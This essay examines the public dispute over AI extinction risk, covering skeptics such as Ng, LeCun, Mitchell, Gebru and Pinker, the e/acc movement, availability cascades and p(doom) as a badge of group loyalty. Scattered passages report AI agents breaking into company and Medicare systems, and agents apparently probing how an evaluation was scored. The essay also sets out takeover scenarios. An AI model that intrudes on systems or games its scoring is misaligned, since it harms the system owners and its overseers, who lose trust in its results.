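Ng said in 2015 that worrying about killer robots was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Even if dangerous AI were that far off, it might make sense to start working early on how to control it. Someone who expects it in 20 years, and thinks learning to control it will take 25, is already late. Dangerous AI also looks closer now than it did then, since AI agents have already broken into a company's computers.

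He also questioned motives, telling the Australian Financial Review in October 2023 that some large companies would rather not compete with open-source AI and were stoking fear of extinction to get laws that would burden it. This is close to Andreessen's argument about bootleggers, but it came from a respected teacher of the subject. Bristow and colleagues list other ways companies gain from talk of extinction. It makes their products sound powerful, attracts investors and recruits, and draws attention away from awkward questions about copyright and surveillance. News outlets gain too, since frightening stories sell. In autumn 2026, after Coxon's resignation, the science writer Philip Ball went further in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calling the extinction story one that the AI industry itself has imposed.

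Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the fullest answer in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He points out that many company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that experts with no ties to the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, who had presented papers at big AI conferences. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

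That is good evidence that the companies did not invent the fear. It doesn't refute Ng's narrower claim that they use it, since an executive can sincerely believe something that is also good for business. But it is less clear now than it was in 2023 that the fear is good for business. LeCun, who agrees with Ng about the risk, told Forlini that telling the public AI could kill everyone is "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine".

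Tyler Johnston, writing in a newsletter critical of the industry, found that industry insiders and political groups were promoting many of the attacks on people who warn about AI. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) admits that well-funded groups are also spreading the warnings.

### Mitchell on machines that are brilliant and obtuse

In a 2019 essay for The New York Times, Mitchell criticized one of Russell's thought experiments. People ask a superintelligent machine to bring carbon dioxide down to its pre-industrial level, and the machine concludes that the easiest way is to get rid of the people. Mitchell thinks such a machine is incoherent, because it would have to understand the world well enough to outwit everyone yet fail to grasp that people who ask for a better climate also want to survive. In her view, general intelligence is bound up with common sense, social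 understanding and values, so it can't be combined with just any goal, and a system that lacked these things would not be superintelligent. She made a similar case in June 2023, when she and LeCun argued against Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark at the Munk Debate, a public event in Toronto.

Later progress has supported part of her argument. As chatbots became more capable, they also became better at working out what people mean, and current ones rarely misread a request as literally as the climate machine does. It now looks less likely that a brilliant machine would destroy the world through a misunderstanding.

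But a machine can understand what people want and still not act on it. A tax lawyer who uses a loophole knows what the legislature intended, but uses it anyway because the client pays for a lower bill. Developers reward an AI system for results that look good to the person or program scoring them, so it may learn to pursue the score. METR's investigators thought that the agents in the Hugging Face attack were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation was scored. The agents could have done this while understanding what OpenAI wanted. Mitchell's argument works against fears of a machine that can't understand us, but people worried about AI now mostly fear one that understands us and does something else.

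### Gebru, Bender and the harms of today

Gebru and Bender became widely known through a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, which they called "stochastic parrots", meaning programs that string words together by probability without knowing what the words mean. Gebru left Google in a dispute over the paper (she says the company fired her) and founded an independent research institute. When the pause letter came out in 2023, she, Bender and two of their coauthors on the paper replied that the harms worth attention were already happening. They said companies were exploiting workers and taking people's data, fake text and images were spreading, and power was becoming concentrated in a few hands.

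Bender thinks the focus on extinction reflects who is doing the worrying. Bristow and colleagues quote her remark that elites are unlikely to suffer harm from AI "unless everyone else on the planet does first". A poor black man in Detroit is much more likely than a technology executive to be wrongly arrested because of faulty face recognition. People worried about extinction reply that a disaster which kills everyone also kills the poor, and that fixing today's harms while ignoring it would be futile. The disagreement is partly about facts, since Gebru and Bender's allies think uncontrollable AI is very unlikely in the foreseeable future. But Bristow and colleagues also find a difference in values. People worried about extinction want to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, while their critics give priority to people who are already badly off. The two groups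 could therefore disagree about where to spend money even if they agreed on every probability.

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from other harms. In their survey experiments, published in 2025, about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain took part. Participants who read about AI wiping out humanity became more worried about that, but no less worried about bias or misinformation. This is evidence against the simplest version of the claim about distraction, but it does not settle the matter, because the experiments did not test the effect on legislators' limited time or foundations' limited budgets.

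The argument has since reappeared in computer security. An OpenAI agent broke into a Medicare website in 2026, and Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, presents the breach as proof that the real danger is mundane and that the laboratories' fixation on a "coming machine god" makes it worse. A company preoccupied with superintelligence may neglect basic security. But someone worried about losing control of AI would, like Korman, want agents to stay within the limits their developers set.

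Gebru also argues that the accelerationists and those who warn of catastrophe are one movement. With the philosopher Émile Torres she coined the acronym TESCREAL for a bundle of overlapping ideologies (transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism), which they trace to twentieth-century eugenics. They say both camps believe that somebody will soon build a machine of almost unlimited power, and that whether a camp promises paradise or apocalypse, the prospect can be used to justify building AI as long as the right people do it.

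This is partly true, since e/acc and the worriers share many beliefs about what AI could do, and several companies that warn of extinction are building the technology they warn about. But the history is oversimplified. Many effective altruists joined the movement to buy malaria nets, and Oliver Habryka, who runs the rationalist forum LessWrong, said he had never met a cosmist. A belief with ugly origins can also be correct, so the history can't tell us whether powerful AI is coming. On that question the evidence since 2023 has gone against Gebru and Bender, because the language models they called "stochastic parrots" now do original mathematics. Their case about present harms is much less affected. A program that unfairly rejects job applicants does damage whether or not it is intelligent, and more capable AI gives companies more ways to misuse it.

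Other critics of superintelligence talk work in machine learning themselves. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of the field, studies AI as an economic and social phenomenon. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, Cerf (2026) asked him whether superintelligence was an absurd concept. Jordan said it wasn't, but called it "a science-fiction term" and said it was very harmful for such talk to dominate public debate. He attributes much of the alarm to naive 25-year-olds at AI companies who have never worked on real products, a description that may fit some of the people who resign but doesn't fit Hinton.

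### Pinker and Alexander, autumn 2026

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker was a skeptic well before the 2023 split. Pinker (2015), in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, accepts that thinking is a kind of physical computation, so he has no objection in principle to machines that think, but he rejects the idea that they would want to take over. In a passage that Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016) reproduces, he says that takeover stories project "alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, and that "the goals are extraneous to the intelligence itself". LeCun and Zador made the same point in 2019.

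People worried about AI catastrophe agree with Pinker that intelligence doesn't come with any particular goals. This is one of their main reasons for worry, because it means that intelligence doesn't come with good goals either. Pinker's argument also requires that developers reliably give AI the goals they intend.

In September 2026, annoyed by Pinker's social media posts, Alexander challenged him to a public debate. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, declined, calling debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". He apologised for any offence but stood by his view that most doom scenarios are "preposterous", starting with the one in which an AI told to make paperclips uses our bodies as raw material. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied on 6 October that he had wanted to read Pinker's old statements aloud on a stage and ask "Really?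 Really?" after each one, rather than to find the truth.

Pinker's main argument is that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observing it and doing experiments. He says people worried about AI instead treat intelligence as a quantity of power that rises from animals through dull and clever humans to an all-knowing AI.

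Alexander answers that his argument requires less than that. He says that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point a later model will surpass humans. He adds that intelligence behaves somewhat like a quantity even outside humans. In rats, primates and birds, as in people, individuals or species that do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Similarly, the AI models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and forecast politics best, often without special training in each.

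Alexander then turns to the record of Pinker, with whom he had disagreed since GPT-3. In a 2022 exchange, which Scott Aaronson describes in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, Pinker and several colleagues were more impressed by that model's blunders and Alexander by its abilities. For example, GPT-3 couldn't say how many trophies are on a table after somebody adds one to two. According to Alexander, Pinker guessed that larger models wouldn't overcome such failures, and said in 2023 that he doubted the technology would improve exponentially. GPT-4 could add the trophies, and by autumn 2026 an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

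Alexander clearly wins on this point. Many skeptical arguments of 2023 relied on things AI could not yet do, and they have lost most of their force. LeCun used to say that the models were less intelligent than a cat. According to Park, he said in Seoul that current AI replays knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software. Those are large exceptions, because an AI that is good at software can help build the next AI.

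Pinker's point about experiments holds up better. AI could improve very quickly at mathematics and programming, because a proof needs no laboratory and a program can be tested within seconds. Learning how a new virus spreads requires evidence from the physical world. This requirement should slow an AI down in biology or manufacturing, though an AI that can pay people to run experiments could still make progress. Alexander's sequence of GPTs also doesn't show what later models will try to do. Someone could accept all of it and still give catastrophe a probability of 1% if they were confident that developers would keep control.

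Pinker returned to the subject at much greater length on 23 November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026). The essay begins with the ending of AI 2027, a scenario Alexander coauthored, in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. Pinker notes drily that 2027 was about six weeks away, although he grants that it was only the year the forecasters thought most likely and that their median dates were later. He also notes that Alexander has put the probability of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three. A podcast later that week, *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (Shermer, 2026), discussed where such precise-sounding estimates come from, among other topics.

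In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, the essayist Hollis Robbins (2026) judges the quarrel in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand. In Robbins's summary, Pinker thinks we have some protection because AI depends on chips and electricity that people make, while Alexander expects people to hand power over to AI voluntarily. That dependence does protect us for now, since an AI that killed the power engineers in 2026 would not last long. But it protects us only while machines can't do the engineers' jobs, and companies are spending heavily to change that. It also offers no protection against an AI that keeps the engineers alive and at work.

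### Two questions, four positions

People's positions in this dispute are clearer if we separate how likely they think catastrophe is from how fast they think AI should be built.

| | Build AI fast | Slow AI down or regulate it strictly |
|---|---|---|
| **Catastrophe is a substantial risk** | Sam Altman and Elon Musk in 2023 | Yoshua Bengio, Scott Alexander |
| **Catastrophe is very unlikely** | Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng, Marc Andreessen | Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender |

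Bengio is easy to place, since CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* (2026) quotes him warning about AI. Gebru has called for slower AI research for reasons unrelated to extinction. Altman signed the extinction statement while his company worked on its next model, and Musk signed the pause letter and announced his own AI company less than four months later. These actions can be consistent, because a person who thinks AI is dangerous but will be built regardless may prefer to be the one who builds it. By autumn 2026 Altman was also talking about slowing down, so judging by his statements, he may now belong further to the right.

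Some people don't fit in any of the four boxes. Buterin wants some technologies to go faster and others slower. Mitchell's argument is about whether the scenarios make sense, and has little bearing on how fast AI should develop. Bristow and colleagues list many other questions that divide people, such as whether open-source models are dangerous, whether intelligence can be measured as a single quantity, and whether AI companies have too much power. They left some references out of their paper to protect the people concerned, because feelings ran so high in 2024.

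People in different rows can want similar laws. Robbins observes that Pinker and Alexander both think AI is dangerous and should be regulated but not banned. Pinker's safeguards include making companies pay for the harm they cause. Alexander wants limits on computing power, and he would support a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours if research on controlling them fails.

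## Was the reaction a cascade?

Some of the accelerationists' and skeptics' reasons for rejecting the alarm were good. But many people who took their side in 2023 had probably not worked through instrumental convergence or the history of banking regulation. They may have joined because people they admired already had. Social scientists call this a cascade, in which each new person who joins adds less independent evidence.

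Kuran and Sunstein (1999), an economist and a legal scholar, applied the idea to public fears in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*. They start from the availability heuristic, people's habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Talk about a danger makes examples easier to recall, so people think the danger more likely and talk about it more. One of their cases is Alar, a chemical that American growers sprayed on apples. In 1989 an environmental group estimated that about one in 4,200 preschool children exposed to it would get cancer. The television programme 60 Minutes repeated the warning in front of a picture of an apple with a skull and crossbones. Many schools stopped serving apples, and one caller asked whether to take apple juice to a toxic waste dump. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated the risk at one in 111,000, and later at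 one in 250,000, but demand for apples had collapsed before it announced the first figure.

### How cascades work

In an informational cascade, people who know little about a question adopt a belief because others seem to hold it. This can be sensible, since nobody has time to investigate everything. In a reputational cascade, people say what others say to win approval or avoid blame, whatever they privately think. The two usually occur together, because people who only pretend to agree make the view look more popular to those trying to find out what is true. A cascade can stay within one profession or circle of activists.

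People can suddenly agree without a cascade. If a million people read the same report and each independently decides that it is nonsense, they reach the same opinion without influencing each other.

Kuran and Sunstein call people who try to start cascades "availability entrepreneurs". They use the term neutrally, since such people may be selfish or altruistic and many believe what they say. Their opponents often respond with the same methods. When environmental groups used the Exxon Valdez oil spill to demand stricter rules, oil and shipping companies reminded the public of earlier false alarms.

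A "counter-cascade" is a cascade set off by reaction against an earlier one and running in the opposite direction. The term seems to be a later extension of the theory, not Kuran and Sunstein's own. Their closest phrase is "concurrent and competing local availability cascades", which they use of American lawyers' opinions about the abortion ruling Roe v. Wade. A lawyer loses standing by defending the ruling in some legal circles and by attacking it in others. But two such cascades could grow side by side without either causing the other. Calling the 2023 reaction a counter-cascade makes the stronger claim that the alarm provoked it.

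*How out-group animosity can shape partisan divisions* offers a mathematical model of how such a cascade might happen. People in the model like to agree with their own group and disagree with the other one. Even if both groups start evenly divided on a question, a few people changing their minds can lead the groups to opposite answers.

### A worked example

Suppose people want to know whether the risk of AI catastrophe is negligible or substantial, and the two are equally likely at the start. Each person privately gets one piece of evidence, a signal, which is right two times in three. They then state their opinions publicly, one at a time, and each person hears the earlier opinions but not the evidence behind them.

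A signal for "negligible" is twice as likely if the risk really is negligible, so it doubles the odds that it is. A signal for "substantial" halves them. The first two speakers both say "negligible", each relying only on their own signal, which takes the odds to 2 × 2, or 4 to 1. The third speaker's signal says "substantial", so for her the odds that the risk is negligible are

4 × 1/2 = 2 to 1

The third speaker therefore says "negligible", against her own evidence. She would have said the same with the opposite signal, so the fourth speaker learns nothing from her answer. He faces the same 4 to 1 odds that she did and says "negligible" whatever his signal, as does everyone after him. After a hundred people have spoken, an outsider who understands this should still put the odds that "negligible" is correct at 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. If the hundred had instead voted secretly on their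 own signals, the majority would have been wrong less than once in a thousand times.

A second audience could have the same question and equally good evidence, but its first two speakers might happen to get signals for "substantial". Everyone after them would then say "substantial". Both audiences would be nearly or completely unanimous, without anyone being stupid or dishonest. Two opening speakers who agree are right 80% of the time, so if both audiences begin with such a pair, the chance that they settle on opposite views is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, or 32%. The chance is probably higher in real life, because people choose their audience partly for who is speaking.

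If a member of the first audience learned about the second and trusted it equally, she would count two signals on each side. The odds would return to even (4 × 1/4 = 1), and she would follow her own signal. But if she thinks the others are cultists or shills, she will ignore them and stay at 4 to 1. If she thinks they are usually wrong, their agreement will make her even more confident, so one cascade will have strengthened the opposing one.

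The example exaggerates how easily people fall into cascades. Someone with contrary evidence that is right nine times in ten would multiply the 4-to-1 odds by 1/9, get 4/9, and disagree with everyone before her. In experiments, too, groups often abandon a bad early choice. *The marginal majority effect* (Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed three experiments in which separate groups faced the same choices, on politics, facts and matters of taste. A worse option generally kept an early lead only if people were strongly drawn to whatever was slightly ahead. Suppose 45% of people choose the worse option when the two are equally popular, and being just ahead adds ten points. It then gets 55% of new choices and keeps its lead. If it starts from 35%, the ten points take it only to 45%, and it loses its lead. So cascades are most likely to go wrong when both answers look about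 equally good to the people choosing, as the arguments about AI must have to many newcomers in 2023.

### June to December 2023

The best evidence of copying is the e/acc label. When Beff Jezos announced the movement on Twitter in May 2022, several people asked what it was. Andreessen, who had answered the extinction statement in June 2023, endorsed the movement's founders in his October manifesto. After Forbes named Verdon in December, The New Atlantis listed other supporters, including Notion cofounder Chris Prucha, Intercom cofounder Ciaran Lee and the science investor Jim O'Neill. Some of those listed had added "e/acc" to their display names or profiles.

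An investor's label may influence people more than other people's labels do. Kuran and Sunstein point out that rich people's stated views put more pressure on others, because the rich have more favours to give or withhold. Garry Tan's incubator chooses which startups to fund, and a founder who adopts his label loses little and might gain. Founders therefore have a plausible motive for copying him, but this doesn't show that any particular founder acted on it.

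In November hundreds of people danced under a banner reading "ACCELERATE OR DIE" at an e/acc club night in San Francisco. Taking part did not always mean agreeing with the movement. The musician Grimes said she deeply disagreed with its ideas but played there because she wanted to encourage discussion in "enemy territory". Rohan Pandey, an AI research engineer who came across e/acc in May or June 2023, told Dodds that its ethics closely matched the aims he already pursued. He seems to have found a name for his own opinions rather than copied other people's. Kuran and Sunstein accept that people sort themselves into camps in this way while cascades are also happening.

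They also observe that some people enjoy being widely disapproved of when a smaller group admires them for it. This seems to fit e/acc well, since its founders thought fear had made the technology world a monoculture and presented themselves as rebels against it.

The label "e/acc" certainly spread by imitation, since hundreds of people did not each come up with the name independently. It is much less clear that beliefs about catastrophe spread with it. A person could add the label without changing their p(doom), and none of this evidence includes anyone's estimates from both before and after they added it.

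### The OpenAI board crisis

On Friday 17 November, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying only that he had been "not consistently candid" with it. Greg Brockman, the company's president, reportedly sided with Altman, while Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, reportedly sided with the other directors. Sutskever was known to be deeply worried about advanced AI. The next day, Axios' *The culture clash behind OpenAI's CEO firing* (2023) acknowledged that the full story was unknown but described a rift between cautious researchers and the entrepreneurs who were selling their work.

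Late on Sunday the board appointed Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming service Twitch, as interim chief executive. Microsoft had invested over $10 billion in OpenAI and had learned of the dismissal only minutes before Altman did. On Monday it said it would hire Altman. The Economist's *Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split in the tech world* presented these events as the most dramatic sign yet of a divide between "doomers" and "boomers". Asia Business Daily's *Altman Dismissal Crisis as Result of Culture War* repeated that account. Crikey remarked that analysts, without much information about the firing, had "defaulted to context".

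Supporters of e/acc were just as quick to interpret Altman's dismissal. Andreessen tweeted "E/acc!", and Verdon wrote that no one would ever trust doomers again. The venture capitalist Ron Conway, without mentioning either camp, compared the dismissal to Apple's removal of Steve Jobs in 1985. Altman soon got his job back, and by 26 December Gulf Times' *Backlash to backlash* (2023) had reported that the affair "emboldened the e/accs".

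This is probably the best candidate for an informational cascade in 2023. The event was dramatic, almost nobody outside the company knew the facts, and an explanation was already available to copy. Axios and The Economist may well have reached it independently, since they knew the same background, but Asia Business Daily plainly took it from The Economist. The explanation also looks at least partly wrong. The board soon added that Altman's lack of transparency had kept it from supervising the company, and Dodds's source later said existential risk had played little role.

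The dismissal gave people a reason to pick a side, because one camp now seemed willing to wreck a company the other admired. But it contained no new information about whether AI would cause a catastrophe, so it didn't justify a change in anyone's p(doom).

### Andreessen's own theory of cascades

In *Availability Cascades*, Andreessen calls Kuran and Sunstein's idea of cascades the most important he has come across in twenty years. The essay doesn't mention AI. He argues that people get worked up about a topic mainly because it happened to be in front of them when a cascade began. In his view, the purpose of journalists, politicians, activists and professors is to start and spread cascades. He says the same of startup founders, who need one to form around their product, and he cheerfully admits that he hopes to start one about cascades.

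The manifesto's author understood very well how a view spreads. This doesn't prove that he planned a cascade against the alarm, and he could have planned one while sincerely believing every word he wrote. But by his own account, founders and their investors do the same thing as activists, so he can't consistently attribute alarm about AI to activists' campaigns and optimism about AI to good sense.

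He also writes that the size of a cascade, or its absence, is no evidence of whether the topic is important. This is a useful warning against judging a view by how many people hold it, but it is slightly too strong. The cascade in the worked example was right 80% of the time, because its first two speakers had evidence. His rule also means that nobody can dismiss the 2023 alarm by pointing out how quickly it spread.

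### Other explanations

The leading skeptics can't have gotten their views from the 2023 reaction, because they had held them for years. Ng's remark about Mars dates from 2015, and LeCun's and Mitchell's main arguments from 2019. The New Atlantis also traces e/acc's wider appeal to older grievances. After the 2016 American election, many people blamed technology companies for the result, and technologists who had expected admiration looked for a new sense of purpose. Some took up the economist Tyler Cowen's argument that American growth had stalled, and in 2019 Cowen and the Stripe cofounder Patrick Collison called for a new study of progress. Many of e/acc's later supporters didn't work on AI, and the alarm may have seemed to them like one more accusation against their industry. These grievances explain who was ready to join e/acc but not the timing.

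Commercial interest is another possible explanation. The Economist noticed that the companies warning of disaster tended to be early leaders with proprietary models, while those playing it down were more often smaller firms trying to catch up with open-source software. Meta had released its Llama model in February 2023, and in a memo leaked in May, Google employees conceded that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat" against open-source competitors. Venture capitalists liked open models, perhaps because the startups they backed could use them to catch up. This explanation fits Andreessen and the French startup Mistral, but it does not fit Mitchell well, since she works at a research institute. Commercial interest also doesn't rule out a cascade, because someone who stands to make money has a good reason to start one.

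Regulation was also on its way. In July seven leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. At the end of October President Biden ordered companies building models above a certain size to notify the government and share their safety tests. The Economist thought the order might slow open-source AI. Andreessen was probably thinking about regulation from the start, since he wrote his June essay in response to the alarm reaching Washington. Someone who put the probability of catastrophe at 5% could oppose such rules, and so could someone who put it at 20% but expected the rules to fail. If opposition to regulation was the main motive, the reaction is weak evidence of what its members believed.

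The simplest explanation is that many people heard the arguments in the spring and didn't find them convincing. Because millions heard them at about the same time, many could have rejected them at once without copying each other. Each camp tends to overlook this possibility when it explains the other. Dan Hendrycks told Dodds that e/acc was a "balm" for researchers who are paid enormous sums to automate other people's jobs. Andreessen had similarly attributed safety researchers' warnings to their pay. Either might be right about some people, but neither remark accounts for opponents who have thought about the question and disagree.

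The skeptical scientists' earlier views clearly explain their reaction better than copying does. Commercial interest and dislike of regulation probably explain much of the reaction among investors. Copying best explains how fast the label spread in the autumn and how quickly people agreed on what the OpenAI crisis meant.

### What would tell the explanations apart

| Explanation | Observation that would support it |
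|---|---|
| Informational cascade | People's anonymous estimates move after they learn what others think, though they have heard no new argument |
| Reputational cascade | Their public statements move, but their anonymous estimates stay the same |
| Earlier views | Their statements from before 2023 already match |
| Commercial interest | Their views change when they change jobs or sell their investments |
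| Opposition to regulation | Their objections rise and fall with proposed laws, while their estimates stay the same |
| Independent judgment | Separate groups that hear the same arguments reach the same conclusion, whoever speaks first |

An anonymous survey of the same engineers and investors in April and December 2023 would have been especially useful. Kuran and Sunstein recommend anonymous polls because people can then give unpopular answers without fear of retaliation. Researchers could still run an experiment like those that Gelastopoulos and colleagues reanalysed. They would give many separate groups the same arguments about AI, and let a skeptic speak first in half of the groups and a worried expert in the other half. If the groups ended up agreeing with whoever spoke first, that would show how easily a cascade can form on this subject, but not that one formed in 2023.

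The events may be impossible to reconstruct. *#MeToo As A Revolutionary Cascade* (Sunstein 2019) argues that when people feel oppressed, outsiders probably can't observe what they really want or how much support they would need before speaking up. Technology investors in San Francisco were not an oppressed group, but some of them apparently felt like dissidents. Investors who are asked now when they first doubted the alarm have an incentive to name an early date.

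### A cascade can be right

The alarm may have been a cascade as well. Someone who knew little about AI could reasonably have signed a statement because Hinton had signed it. The statement's preamble, about the difficulty of speaking up, also fits Kuran and Sunstein's description of people who keep a view to themselves until enough others voice it. In their hypothetical example, people who stress the danger of global warming are treated as fanatics, so others who agree hide their opinion and action comes late. The founders of e/acc similarly described themselves as saying publicly what the industry was too timid to say.

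None of this makes either side wrong. Kuran and Sunstein mostly discuss scares about small risks, but they add that the same process can keep people calm about a large one. They also describe how attitudes to second-hand smoke reversed within about 25 years. At first, anyone who asked a smoker to move risked an angry reply, but later smokers risked ostracism. Opinion changed faster than the scientific evidence accumulated. Kuran and Sunstein think many people went on to exaggerate the danger, but second-hand smoke does kill people.

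In a cascade, the number of supporters deserves less weight, because thousands of signatures on a letter, or thousands of profiles with "e/acc" in them, may contain little more evidence than the judgments of the few people who made up their minds first. What those people knew is more informative than the size of the crowd. In the case of AI, they include Hinton and Bengio on one side and LeCun on the other, who know the same research and disagree about what it will lead to.

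## How did a probability come to show which side a person is on?

In early 2023, most people who shared their p(doom)s already agreed that AI was dangerous and were comparing how dangerous they thought it was. The number taught listeners something about a speaker's reasoning but little about which side the speaker was on, because nearly everyone in the conversation was on the same side. Once the accelerationists had a name and a following, listeners could also use the number to tell which side a speaker was on.

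### Autumn 2023

Few people had heard of e/acc in the spring, but by September people on Twitter were making fun of the new labels. The culture newsletter Studio Dirt listed "safetycels" alongside doomers and decels, and quoted a user who called such labels "pronouns for tech people". It also reproduced a tweet of 7 September challenging someone to name ten offshoots of e/acc, the way a music fan might test whether someone really knows a band. In these jokes, a position on AI is a sign of belonging to a group.

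TechCrunch's *Effective accelerationism, doomers, decels, and how to flaunt your AI priors* (2023) followed in November. In statistics, a prior is the probability a person gives to something before looking at new evidence, and it is meant to be revised. The headline is partly a joke, but a prior is harder to revise once someone has flaunted it, because other people will notice the change and ask what it means. TechCrunch also called the positions "political perspectives", months before any American politician had much to say about e/acc.

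In December Kevin Roose of The New York Times devoted a column to p(doom), which had become a common topic of conversation in Silicon Valley. A few days later he reported on an e/acc party called "Keep AI Open", in an article that DT Next ran in India as *The Automation Race*. He wrote that the movement's members had bonded over memes, late-night conversations and "shared scorn" for decels and doomers. By 26 December Gulf Times was describing Silicon Valley as split between accelerationists and decels, and its definition of "decel" as anyone who stood in the way of progress left no room for people who hadn't decided.

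Most of these examples are about labels, so they are only indirect evidence about stated probabilities. But a doomer is someone who expects doom, so a person who states a high p(doom) has more or less claimed the label. A low p(doom) is weaker evidence of a person's side, since someone can think catastrophe unlikely without wanting AI to go faster. Listeners often assumed that people who gave low numbers were accelerationists anyway. openparliament.ca's *On effective accelerationism, would you say yes or no?* records a speaker in Canada's Parliament questioning a witness and describing e/acc as the mantra of Marc Andreessen and Yann LeCun. LeCun thinks the danger is negligible, but he shares little of e/acc's philosophy.

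### Why one number is enough

A p(doom) is short enough to fit in a social media profile, unlike an explanation of why instrumental convergence does or does not apply to language models. People can also compare two p(doom)s without knowing which event or time span each speaker means. They can see that 50% is more than 5%, even though the comparison may be meaningless.

Nobody can soon check a stated probability of catastrophe. A weather forecaster who gives a 90% chance of rain on a day that turns out sunny may be embarrassed by evening, and one who does so every week could lose her job. Someone who puts the risk of extinction from AI at 90%, or at zero, can go years without embarrassment. Without the usual penalty for careless forecasts, other considerations have more influence on the probabilities people state.

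A stated probability can be a sign of loyalty, even though anyone can state one, because giving the wrong number to the wrong people can hurt the speaker's prospects. A founder who tells accelerationist investors that she puts the chance of extinction at 60% may not get their money, and a job applicant who tells a safety organisation that he puts it at 0.01% may have to explain why he wants the job. People on each side know this, so they tend to believe a number that would annoy the other side.

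Extreme numbers also identify a camp better than moderate ones. Suppose a room contains equal numbers of concerned people and accelerationists, who state their estimates as follows:

| Stated p(doom) | Share of the concerned | Share of the accelerationists |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 2% | 60% |
| 1% to 20% | 38% | 38% |
| Above 20% | 60% | 2% |

If a stranger in this room says "0.5%", the odds that he is an accelerationist are 60 to 2, or about 97%. If he says "10%", the odds are even, so his answer doesn't show which side he is on. A woman who believes 10% and wants people to know she is worried therefore has a reason to say 30%, and an accelerationist who also believes 10% has a reason to say zero. If enough people do this, there will be fewer honest answers in the middle, and listeners will learn more about a speaker's side from the number but less about what the speaker believes. These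 figures are invented, and it would take survey data to show whether real estimates moved this way.

### Loyal answers and loyal beliefs

Psychologists and political scientists have found two ways in which loyalty can change what people say about facts. One is expressive reporting, in which people deliberately misstate their beliefs out of loyalty. The political scientists Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks tested for it in January 2017, just after the White House had insisted that Donald Trump's inauguration had drawn a record crowd. *Misinformation or Expressive Responding?* (2018) describes how they showed American adults two photographs of the National Mall in Washington, one from Trump's inauguration and one from Barack Obama's in 2009. The crowd in Obama's was plainly much bigger.

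The researchers asked some of the participants which photograph had more people in it, a question they could answer just by looking. Among people who had voted for Trump, 15% chose the emptier photograph, compared with 2% of Hillary Clinton's voters and 3% of people who had not voted. Most of the 15% had probably recognised the pictures, understood the political point of the question, and answered to show support for Trump rather than to report what they saw.

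The experiment also shows the limits of expressive reporting, since 85% of Trump's voters gave the obvious answer even during a heated public argument about the subject. People might go further with p(doom), because no photograph could show they were wrong.

The other way is identity-protective reasoning, in which people really come to believe what their group believes, because they examine unwelcome evidence harder than welcome evidence. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and his colleagues demonstrated it with a small arithmetic problem, in a study of 1,111 Americans called *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*. One version of the problem was about a skin cream:

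| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Patients who did not | 107 | 21 |

The cream did more harm than good, since 223 of its 298 users improved (75%), compared with 107 of the 128 others (84%). It seems to work at first glance because 223 is by far the biggest number. Most participants got this wrong, though the ones who were good with numbers did better. Kahan's team then gave other participants the same figures as a table about cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns, with crime going up or down in place of the rash. These participants were more likely to find the right answer when it suited their politics, by about 25 percentage points among the least numerate and about 45 among the most numerate.

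Attempts to repeat the study have had mixed results, particularly on whether numerate people are more biased. Even so, numeracy evidently protects people from bias less than one would hope, and most of the people who argue about p(doom) are very numerate. Kahan also points out that this kind of reasoning can benefit the person who does it. An engineer's opinion about extinction has almost no effect on whether it happens, but it may well determine which colleagues invite her to dinner, whether she works at a safety organisation or goes to e/acc parties.

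A founder who tells an audience "zero" but privately believes 5% is reporting expressively and might say 5% in an anonymous survey, while one who has talked himself into zero will say zero there as well. Neither experiment was about AI, and both relied on party loyalties that Americans had held for years, while the AI camps of 2023 were a few months old. The experiments make it plausible that loyalty distorts p(doom)s, but they don't measure how often it does.

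### Tools, agents and 111 experts

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field, a researcher on a Cambridge fellowship in AI safety, starts from the gap between the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the risk at 99%, and LeCun, who in 2023 put it below 1%. Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. Field also wrote to about 100 doctoral students, roughly 20 LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers who had taken part in the same fellowship. About 10% replied, giving 111 participants, 87 of whom reached the last third of the survey. Two thirds of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety.

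Participants rated how far they agreed with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5, and said how soon they thought anyone should build AGI. Field found that the answers went together in two clusters:

- **AI as a controllable tool.** People with this view tend to agree that future AI will have no goals of its own, that people can always turn it off if it behaves badly, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. They also want AGI sooner.
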